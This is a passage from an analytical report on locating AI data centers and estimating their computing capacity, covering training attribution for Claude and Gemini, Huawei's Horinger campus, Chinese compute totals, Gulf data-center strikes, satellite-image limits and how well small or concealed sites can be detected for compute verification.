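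Neither statement identifies a model. Albergotti's report that Anthropic trains on part of Rainier in the evening is evidence that some training happens there, but it covers the project as a whole and doesn't name any models. Anthropic could have used the chips to pretrain a new Claude model, improve an existing one, or run small experiments that never became a product.

Rainier also extends beyond New Carlisle. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that Rainier has sites in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Anthropic said Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in late October 2025, less than two weeks after the Amazon executive counted about 500,000 in Indiana. If both figures are right, about half the chips were outside Indiana.

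Epoch AI speculatively names Anthropic as the user of the Canton site. The mention of Mississippi makes this a little more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Amazon also has a site at Ridgeland and the source did not specify which one belongs to Rainier.

An analyst can therefore say with confidence that Anthropic uses New Carlisle, and with somewhat less confidence that it has trained models on chips like the ones at that site. To claim that Anthropic trained a particular Claude model there, the analyst would need a statement that covers both the model and the site. Kaplan's figures show how much computing Anthropic used but not where.

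A model's release date can also suggest the wrong training period. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If so, much of its training took place before Fable 5.0 was released, when fewer of New Carlisle's buildings were running.

### Gemini and training across several campuses

A model may not have a single training site. Google said in its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one on chips in several data centers, which it did not name.

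One way to spread training over two campuses works like this:

1. Each campus holds a complete copy of the model.
2. The campuses process different batches of text at the same time, and each works out how its copy should change.
3. They send each other these changes and average them.
4. Both copies apply the same average, so they stay identical, and the next step begins.

The main obstacle is the amount of data in step 3. If a model has a trillion parameters and each change takes up two bytes, each campus has to send 2 terabytes per step, which takes 1.6 seconds over a 10-terabit-per-second link. That delay is tolerable if a step involves 20 seconds of computing, but if it involves only one second, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Distance matters much less, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

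SemiAnalysis accounts for this kind of training by ranking groups of campuses as single "AI supercomputers". According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the top two groups in SemiAnalysis's ranking are both Google's. One is around Omaha and includes Council Bluffs, Iowa, and the other is around Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis puts the Columbus group at more than 1 GW, with about 500 MW for AI.

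New Carlisle came only fourth in that ranking, whereas Epoch AI expected it to be the first site to reach 1 GW. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as one site. Epoch AI includes only buildings that are close together, and notes that even these may not share a network. SemiAnalysis groups campuses that it believes can work together. For attribution, this grouping is closer to how Google trains models, but the connections between campuses are harder to verify because the cables are thin and usually underground.

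Public evidence does not link a particular Gemini model to Omaha or Columbus. Google owns the chips, the campuses are large enough to train one, and Google has said it trains across sites, but all of this is also true of other Google campuses. Epoch AI is right to mark Google DeepMind as only a speculative user at Omaha, even though the lab and the site have the same parent company.

Companies can divide training by stage as well as by place. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Later training appears to account for much of the improvement, and a company could do it at a different site from the pretraining. A claim about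 where a company trained a model should therefore specify the stage.

Spreading a run over several sites also weakens the capacity test, because a site too small to have done the whole run may still have done part of it. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need 334 days for 10²⁶ operations, so an analyst might reasonably exclude it. Five such sites could finish together in 67 days if the links between them did not slow training. Real links would slow it somewhat, but the run could still take less than four months at 60% of that speed.

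## Sites in China and the Gulf, where public records are scarce

In the United States, an analyst who finds a row of generators can often look up how many the owner has a permit to install. Such permits are much harder to find for data centers in China and the Gulf states. Analysts can use the same kinds of satellite images there, but for everything else they depend on official announcements, tenders, company documents and the local press.

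The lack of regulatory documents most limits what analysts can learn about a site's future. Epoch AI finds that future development is harder to predict without them, especially before construction starts on any buildings. Mistakes are also harder to catch. A permit confirmed the nominal capacity of the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, but an analyst studying a Chinese site often has to estimate capacity from the towers alone.

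Announcements can reveal that a site exists but little about its capacity. China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) reports that Envision Group has finished a 120,000 m² AI facility in Inner Mongolia, which the company calls the world's largest single unit of its kind. That is enough to start looking at images. But the building would support 192 MW at the average power density of American hyperscale sites (1,600 watts per square meter) and 600 MW at the density of a packed AI hall (5,000 watts per square meter).

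Press reports sometimes provide details that images cannot show. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference rather than training. The report identifies the user, the chips and their purpose, but it relies on unnamed sources and describes only a plan.

Analysts can also use Chinese policy to narrow their search. A national program called "East Data, West Compute" steers new data centers toward designated hubs, including western ones in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* examines some of these clusters together with the substations, power stations, and wind and solar farms that support them. Each hub is still a far larger search area than Madison County, Mississippi.

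### Maps that don't line up

Maps can mislead analysts even after they have found a site's approximate location. Berka, John and Flores Soto (2026) mapped a cluster of data centers northwest of Beijing for a design-studio project, *Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN*. They found misaligned streets on Google's maps and blurred areas around some data centers. Baidu Maps, a Chinese service, often showed locations more accurately but had little information about particular sites. Some Chinese websites and databases were not accessible from abroad. So they combined satellite images with policy documents and checked locations by hand across several platforms.

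Streets on Chinese maps can be misaligned with satellite images because China requires public maps to use a coordinate system that shifts positions, often by several hundred meters, while many satellite images use the standard global system. A point copied from a Chinese map may therefore land on the wrong building. Analysts can correct this by matching road junctions and roof shapes instead of relying on the coordinates. Blurring is specific to the particular map, so an image from another supplier may show the site clearly.

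Where a substation is enclosed, analysts can't see the transformers and have to rely more on cooling equipment and backup generators to recognize a data center.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a Chinese AI site covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye bought sharp commercial images of the campus, which has three zones (West, South and North) on land where villages once stood.

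The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, so the cooling equipment, not the shape of the halls, shows which ones hold AI chips. An August 2026 image shows three cooling towers and a few small chillers on the roof of one North zone building and no visible cooling on another. Two buildings in the South zone have many more towers and chillers. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North zone probably didn't just have towers still to be installed. Cottier and Bye left the North zone out because densely packed AI servers would need far more cooling.

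That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling model estimated their total IT power at 286 MW, based on the type, size and number of cooling units. The other reason to think the campus is used for AI is that Huawei's own documents indicate it has "hypernode" servers, which Huawei designed mainly for training and running large models.

Land clearing began in all three zones after an official ceremony on October 8, 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then follows the campus building by building:

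| Building | Earlier observation | Evidence for the start | Site total after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | Feb 24, 2025: structure complete | Jun 11, 2025: color on some cooling fans | 42 MW, 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 4 (South) | Mar 5, 2026: crane overhead, no vapor | May 12, 2026: colored fans, parked cars | 87 MW, 41,000 |
| 5 (South) | May 12, 2026: almost complete | Aug 18, 2026: colored fans | 170 MW, 81,000 |
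| 2 (West) | Jun 7, 2026: complete, equipment still around it | Dec 22, 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW, 104,000 |
| 6 (South) | Aug 18, 2026: under construction | Feb 17, 2028 (estimate) | 351 MW, 141,000 |

The first three starting dates are image dates, so each building could have started earlier. The previous observation was 107 days earlier for Building 1, 68 for Building 4 and 98 for Building 5.

Building 1 has the best evidence that it is running. Besides the colored fans, an image from March 2026 appears to show water vapor above some of its cooling towers. The two signs were seen nine months apart.

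Building 4 shows that a finished exterior can be misleading. By February 2025 its structure was complete except for several cooling towers, and by June most of the paving and landscaping was done. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days after the roof is finished, which would have put the start no later than July 2025. The building reached full operation about seven to ten months after that. The missing towers were a sign of this delay, and Epoch AI's rule does postpone the estimated start while cooling is incomplete.

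Building 5 matters most, because it accounts for 40,000 of the 81,000 H100-equivalents. The only evidence that it was operating is an August image that shows a complete building and color on some of the fans. Fans also turn during testing, and Epoch AI concluded that this was happening at Meta's Eagle Mountain site, where construction was still going on around the buildings. Building 5 was more likely operating than in testing, but if it was still in testing, Horinger had only about half the computing capacity that Epoch AI lists for August.

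For Building 2, a local government notice provided some of the information that a permit would in the United States. According to the notice, a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was complete and added three months for installing servers.

### The assumptions behind 81,000

To estimate the number of chips from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building started. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips, with all the 910Bs in Building 1. One 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

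As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's sales. Huawei had shipped an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for one of China's largest sites, but the test is weak because 5% or 20% would also have been plausible.

Epoch AI also assumes that the buildings are only partly full. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the Horinger New Area. (The match with the 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip is a coincidence.) As a result, the timeline reaches only 216 MW when all four buildings are running, although their cooling could support 286 MW. The occupancy rate lowers the present estimate as well as the projections.

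The rack occupancy rate is an average for a whole district that includes other data centers, so Huawei's new AI halls could be much fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the current estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

The projection for Building 6 depends even more on reports. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips from Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumed they would be the 950DT version, based on the expected opening date, and applied the 76% rate to get 76,000 chips. These would add 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.49 per chip, which is less than the older 910C provides. Building 6 would therefore add more power than Building 5 (135 MW against 83 MW) but slightly less computing capacity. At 0.49 H100-equivalents per chip, DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would equal about 78,000 H100s, nearly as much as all of Horinger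 today.

Epoch AI based the date for Building 6 on two precedents. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. There is little evidence about construction beyond 2028, and analysts don't have the air permits they could look for in Virginia. Huawei had not begun Building 3 by August 2026, and one report suggests that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings in an unconfirmed second phase.

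### Seven percent of Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye compared Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents with the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI then gave for Colossus 2, which makes Horinger about 7% as large. Given the confidence interval for Horinger alone, the ratio could be anywhere from 3% to 13%. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1,475,000 for Colossus 2 lowers the ratio to 5.5%.

The comparison somewhat understates Horinger's relative size, because Epoch AI's general formulas contain no occupancy rate. With full racks, Horinger would reach nearly 10% of the earlier Colossus 2 figure. None of these adjustments changes the main finding that the American site is many times larger.

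Horinger is much closer to Colossus 2 in power than in computing capacity. Its 170 MW is 18% of the 946 MW in the earlier estimate for Colossus 2. Each megawatt supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger and about 1,180 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips do less computing for the same electricity. An analyst who applied the American ratio to Horinger would get 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate. Knowing whose chips a Chinese site uses therefore matters a great deal when estimating its computing capacity from its power.

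Cottier and Bye searched the major Chinese hubs and found only two sites, VNET's Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's Wuhu, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the size of one campus does not show how much computing China has, because a country can also spread its chips over hundreds of smaller buildings.

### Lists built from documents

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) tries to list Chinese AI computing facilities. Strider sells intelligence from public sources, and SCSP is a nonprofit that works on American technological competitiveness. They searched Chinese-language sources for facilities called "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" that authoritative Chinese sources describe as serving deep learning, machine learning or similar work. They included only sites owned by a Chinese organization and announced before March 2025.

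Strider found 207 sites, of which 106 were operational and 101 only announced. Two are outside China, one in Jakarta and one in Pasig, in the Philippines. Strider recorded each site's address, dates, computing capacity, owners and suppliers where it could.

Strider's method section mentions no check against satellite images. Documents can reveal a site before construction starts, or one that no photograph would show, such as the computing center on Strider's list that is 30 m under the sea off Hainan. But an announced center may never open, and one that does may be much smaller than announced. Strider counted a project as operational once any phase was running and credited phased projects with their maximum planned capacity.

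Strider's criteria also differ from Epoch AI's. Eight of Strider's operational sites opened in 2016 or earlier, whereas Epoch AI mostly limits its database to sites that started in 2024 or later. Other counts of Chinese sites also vary widely because their definitions differ. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 60 intelligent computing centers, 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large or very large data centers for 2023. An analyst at a government-affiliated institute, cited by Strider and SCSP, counted more than 250 AI centers finished or under construction by mid-2024.

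Most sites on Strider's list are small. The 94 operational sites with a known capacity total about 350 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). If those figures are for 16-bit operations, the average site has the computing power of about 3,800 H100s, and Horinger alone would match 21 average sites. A long list of sites can therefore leave out most of a country's computing power if it omits a few large campuses.

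### Why national totals disagree

Published totals of China's computing capacity differ by a factor of eight. An H100 performs 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, so 1 EFLOPS at 16 bits equals about 1,010 H100s. The table converts every total in EFLOPS at this rate, although only the June 2025 figure is known to be for 16-bit numbers.

| Total | Date | What it counts | EFLOPS | H100-equivalents |
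|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strider and SCSP, operational | Early 2025 | Planned capacity of sites at least partly open | 350 | 350,000 |
| Strider and SCSP, all | Early 2025 | The same plus announced sites | 750 | 760,000 |
| Chinese government | Jun 2025 | AI computing | 788 | 800,000 |
| Chinese government | End of 2025 | AI computing | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| Chip count, inside China | Apr 2026 | Chips bought, smuggled or made in China | – | 1.8 million |
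| Chip count, with rented chips | Apr 2026 | The same plus chips rented abroad | – | 2.8 million |

The June 2025 figure appears in Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. The last two rows come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which is based on chips rather than buildings. It counts about 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers imported legally, 452,000 smuggled in, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and 1,026,000 that Chinese companies can use remotely in other countries.

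Some of the disagreement reflects growth, since the dates span more than a year. Number formats account for more of it. According to Hanso, the government's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing refers to 32-bit numbers. Strider and SCSP could not consistently find the format for each site, so their 750 EFLOPS total mixes formats. It looks seven times as large as the 105 EFLOPS target for AI that they compare it with. They estimate that 105 EFLOPS at 32 bits equals about 210 at 16 bits, which would halve that ratio. That doubling is shaky, because an H100 is about 15 times as fast with ordinary 16-bit AI calculations as with standard 32-bit ones.

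The government's end-of-2025 figure comes from a speech that a reader cited in reply to ChinaTalk. If it is measured at 16-bit precision, it is within about 12% of ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China a few months later. This agreement is encouraging, but the official figure doubled in six months, and the research firm IDC had projected only 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, so the government may have changed what it counts.

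ChinaTalk's total has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate based on demand for Chinese AI models also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude. Smuggling is one source of this uncertainty. After news of one alleged $2.6 billion scheme, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

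Chips rented abroad are the largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk estimated them from tender documents, reports about particular clusters and an allowance for undiscovered ones. An image of such a cluster might show a data center in Malaysia, for example, but not that its customer was Chinese. Even a complete map of data centers in China would therefore leave out more than a third of ChinaTalk's total.

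### Strikes on Gulf data centers

Plans in the Gulf are also easier to find than confirmed facts. In May 2025, Emirati leaders presented a 5 GW complex in Abu Dhabi, and officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites interviewees who said OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026. Naming OpenAI as the user based on the announcement would therefore have been premature. Khazna's announcements were a similarly poor guide to construction at Ajman.

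The same report describes Iranian drone attacks on American data centers in the Gulf, launched the day after the first US and Israeli strikes of the 2026 war. More than six months later, Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had told customers to move their data to other regions and had not said when repairs would be finished.

In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports that satellite images supported the claim of a strike. Iran said it acted because Amazon supported the US military's use of AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets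 in Iran War* (2026) likewise argues that the sites became targets because Washington had made them useful to its military.

Images of a damaged roof can confirm that something hit a building, but not that the servers inside are beyond repair. The evidence that the Amazon sites stayed offline came from reporting and from Amazon's instructions to customers. The strikes also show that estimating capacity from equipment can mislead, because a data center with a patched roof and intact cooling could look ready for use while its computers are off. These were cloud facilities, and the reports don't establish how many AI chips they held.

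### Limits on images of the region

The war also cut the supply of sharp satellite images. Planet first announced a 14-day delay, then withheld images of nearly 800 places in Iran at the US government's request. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об'єктів Ірану* (2026) relays a BBC report that the company restored access in early July. BBC analysts could then see damage in Isfahan and Bushehr that had been out of view since March 9.

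The restrictions continued. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) said in September that American companies had been withholding images of the conflict since April. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of new government pressure on the companies. That article includes a Planet image of a Saudi airport from September 18, so the limits evidently did not cover everything. In early December, *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) again reported limits on images of the Middle East.

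US officials and members of Congress fear that Iran uses such images to target American military sites, according to NEWSru.co.il. In Abdel-Ghani's headline, the motive is instead to hide the effects of the government's own strikes. The government could have both motives. Withholding new images does little to hide a data center, because the building doesn't move and older pictures remain in circulation. Iran's first drones hit the Amazon sites before March 9. New images are more useful for judging whether an attack worked and whether to repeat it.

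Journalists found a partial way around the limits, though they relied on images that Iran chose to publish. Kelevitch describes how The Washington Post assessed 15 American military sites and counted at least 228 damaged buildings and pieces of equipment. The newspaper found 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images, which remained available. The free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show most of the detail, but they can reveal whether a published image shows the wrong place or a large burned area that doesn't exist.

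People who track data centers could use Sentinel-2 in a similar way. It would still show land clearing, new roofs and perhaps the destruction of a large hall. It would not show the cooling fans needed for most capacity estimates, or the colored flecks that suggest a building is running. A 14-day delay in releasing images would hardly matter for construction that takes two years. Withholding images for months would be more harmful, because it would widen the range of possible dates for every later stage.

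If satellites keep photographing an area while the company that runs them withholds its images, an analyst can reconstruct the missing months after the company reopens its archive, as the BBC did for Iran. But companies often photograph a commercial site only when a customer asks, and customers may not order images they can't receive, so there may be no images of those months to recover.

Analysts may also be able to get images from suppliers outside the United States. An analyst who relied entirely on American suppliers could lose access to images of a Gulf site because of a US government decision, even if neither the site's owner nor the host country objected. Turkey's Göktürk-1 satellite has a resolution of 70 cm, according to Kelevitch, which is good enough for large buildings but too coarse for counting the small fans on a chiller. Airbus, a European company, sells images at 30 cm, and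 Epoch AI already buys from it.

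## How much is missed: coverage, automated search and small or hidden sites

Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026. Some of the rest is in buildings that its researchers looked for and didn't find, but much of it is in buildings they never tried to list. The difference matters little to an investor who wants a picture of the industry, but governments that might agree to limit AI development would need to know whether a rival could run a large data center unnoticed.

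### How Epoch AI calculates coverage

Coverage is the share of the world's AI compute at located sites:

coverage = H100-equivalents at located sites / H100-equivalents implied by chip sales

The numerator is the sum of the estimates for individual sites. The denominator comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have delivered since 2022. For Nvidia, the largest designer, Epoch AI divides the revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price.

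| Date | Sites | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | about 99 | 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) |

The first figure, 17%, comes from about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the 13 sites, out of roughly 15 million worldwide. Coverage then nearly tripled in ten months, but the 13 or so sites that Epoch AI added between September and December raised it by only two percentage points. The added sites may be smaller, and the world total keeps growing. It reached about 20 million by May 2026, so if Epoch AI had found nothing new, its 2.5 million would have fallen to 12.5% of the total.

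The 90% interval for the share of the world's AI compute that Epoch AI has located runs from less than a third to nearly four-fifths. Uncertainty in the sales figures could explain most of this width, since most of their intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If the world total is equally uncertain, coverage estimated at 46% could be anywhere from 31% to 69%, even if the estimate for every site were perfect.

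Nvidia's own disclosures can be used to check the sales model. Its chief executive said it had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. The Hopper estimate is too high and the Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, so the errors partly cancel out. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's. That is a good result, but Nvidia is the best-documented company, so it is little evidence of the model's accuracy for Amazon, whose chip sales Epoch AI is least sure of.

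The coverage figure is also slightly circular for Amazon's chips, because Epoch AI uses the large sites that run them to set a minimum for the number Amazon has deployed. An overestimate at New Carlisle could therefore raise both the numerator and the denominator, making the figure look better supported than it is.

Timing is another source of error, because Epoch AI counts chips once the designer has delivered them, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, and they may not start running for weeks or months. The world total grew by about 5 million H100-equivalents in the six months to May 2026, so a three-month delay would mean that about 2.5 million of the 20 million were not yet running. Unless the coverage estimate already allows for this, 46% of delivered chips would be about 53% of running ones. Epoch AI's total also doesn't subtract retired chips, which makes coverage look slightly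 too low, and leaves out smaller chip designers, which makes it look too high.

### Most of the missing compute has a known owner

Sites missing from the database are usually not secret. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and these companies are open about owning data centers. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so a Google data hall from 2021 would normally be absent even if Google has since filled it with new AI chips.

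Epoch AI also prioritizes large sites but acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 200 sites of 50 MW each (10 GW in total) could power 10 million H100-equivalents. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 facilities, so there are many candidates.

In a July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten examined the gap by ownership, using Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. (They write "chips", but the total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to "other" customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "other" for buyers outside the largest cloud companies, AI developers and China, so it includes ordinary businesses as well as unknown buyers.

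Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100-equivalents would be two-thirds of Colossus 2, and a site of that size would need hundreds of megawatts and a great deal of cooling. These power and cooling needs limit what an owner could hide far more tightly than the sales records do.

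Some owners have a motive for secrecy. ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 2% of the world total. Epoch AI doesn't count smuggled chips as Chinese, so its ownership data probably assigns them to whoever bought them first.

Subtracting the chips at known sites from the chips sold would not reveal a hidden site. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of a world total of 20 million, and that total may be wrong by millions. Finding the site requires locating the building or a person who knows about it.

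### Searching with software

People have found data centers by eye in a county or a business park, but a national search would need software. An image classifier is a program that learns from labeled pictures to score how much each new picture resembles a data center. The operator chooses the score above which the program flags a building. With a lower cutoff, the program misses fewer data centers but flags more warehouses.

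The researcher Joshua Clymer published such a program, *Data Center Classifier*, in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The smallest is annotated as a small university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A classifier that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest miss was 3.2 MW and the sample had nothing between that and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, not necessarily at 10 MW.

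The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of large sites. If a classifier finds all *n* sites in a test, its true miss rate is below the following value with 95% confidence:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a search finds every site in a random test sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 26% for a sample of 10 sites, 10% for 30 and 3% for 100. A program that misses a quarter of large data centers would be useful for research but a poor basis for a treaty.

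Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how often the classifier flagged ordinary buildings, which matters just as much in a wide search. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings of roughly the right size, of which 100 are AI data centers. If the software finds all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of the flagged buildings are AI data centers. If it wrongly flagged 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and about half the flags would be correct.

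A thousand false alarms would be manageable. Archived high-resolution images of all 1,100 flagged buildings would cost about $21,000 at SkyWatch's lowest rate, and an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each building would need about seven working weeks. Buying images for the software's initial search would cost more, since a 10 MW hall of 2,000 m² covers only 20 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. A practical search might use free images to list large or new roofs and buy high-resolution images only of those, but it would miss any hall left off that list.

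Electricity records can shorten the list of candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining them with images and regard the two sources as independent. They are only partly independent, because a factory with rows of cooling towers is also likely to use a lot of power day and night. Electricity records might quickly rule out the warehouses among the false alarms, but not most of the factories.

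### From a large campus to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten also examine why smaller sites should be harder to detect, which reduces the reliance on Clymer's small sample. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent and look at which cooling equipment an operator would buy at each size. The table combines their figures, which come mostly from American government surveys, with a rough chiller count for the largest size, scaled from the 119 chillers for 200 MW at Colossus 2.

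| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling | How common it is on US commercial buildings | Others with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | About 60 large chillers, or banks of towers | Very rare in such numbers | Large industrial plants, bitcoin mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² | Paper mills, chemical plants, university campuses |
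| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A data center's cooling equipment stops being distinctive between 10 MW and 1 MW. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a smaller site normally uses the same air-cooled units as a hospital. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with condensers like those behind a shop. Sharper images would not help much at that size, because the equipment would still look ordinary.

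Aircraft and drones therefore face nearly the same limit. They can resolve details of a few centimeters and photograph a building from the side, but their images still show only its exterior.

Electricity use becomes less distinctive over the same range of sizes. Computers that run around the clock draw a high, flat load, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would certainly notice a 10 MW customer with such a load, but it would have others like it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese sites. Factories and cryptocurrency mines add to the number of large, steady loads. A utility could give investigators a list of these customers, but its meters alone would not show which of them run AI chips.

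Koopmanschap and Barten infer that there are roughly 1,325 to 30,000 data centers above 1 MW. The lower end should be 335, because they used the top of the range for 10 MW sites as the minimum. The correction doesn't affect their argument, since hospitals, hotels and refrigerated warehouses with similar loads would still outnumber the data centers. A 100 kW load is typical of a mid-size business with refrigeration.

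They conclude that analysts can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly with satellites, if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They say this threshold is based on only one piece of open research. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that no public study reflects. Their paper does not cover ordinary processors or gaming GPUs.

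The amount of computing a site can hold undetected is also likely to grow. Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so the detection limit depends on a site's power, and each new generation of chips does more computing per megawatt. At Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI estimates about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the building that opened in 2024 and projects about 5,000 for the one due in 2028. At those rates, a 10 MW site would go from 5,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. An analyst who could still find every site above 10 MW would miss far more computing at smaller sites.

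### When the owner wants to hide

These estimates assume that the owner builds in the ordinary way. An owner trying to hide a site can weaken each of the usual signs, though this takes more money or sacrifices speed or efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they say one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

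This range is Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment rather than a measurement. Nobody has published a test in which one team disguises a data center and another looks for it, and they call the subject under-investigated. Being unable to rule out a hidden data center is also not evidence that one exists. The range is best read as the size at which an inspector should stop relying on images alone.

Large sites are still harder to hide than small ones. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs a large crew, many suppliers and about as much power as a small city, and investigators could learn about it through any of these. A site of 1,000 employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents, so informants and company records become less useful at about the same site size as images do. The four methods that Koopmanschap and Barten analyze in most detail (satellites, aircraft, power records and general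 information gathering) all become less effective as sites get smaller, and combining them can't fully make up for that.

Other sensors are mostly useful once analysts suspect a particular site. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Thermal satellites might also help confirm a suspected site. Monitoring internet traffic is not very promising, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips on the site's internal network.

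Monitoring depends on access as much as on technology. A government can photograph another country from orbit without asking, but it needs permission to fly over that country's territory and a utility's cooperation to read its meters. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which would leave them less dependent on a rival's consent. Satellite imagery is the most obvious such means.

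### Remote sensing in an AI agreement

No agreement of this kind exists, but researchers have written detailed proposals. Most would have governments or companies declare their large data centers. Inspectors would then check that the declared sites follow the rules and search for undeclared ones. Remote sensing is mainly for the search, though it can also show whether a declared campus has gained a building.

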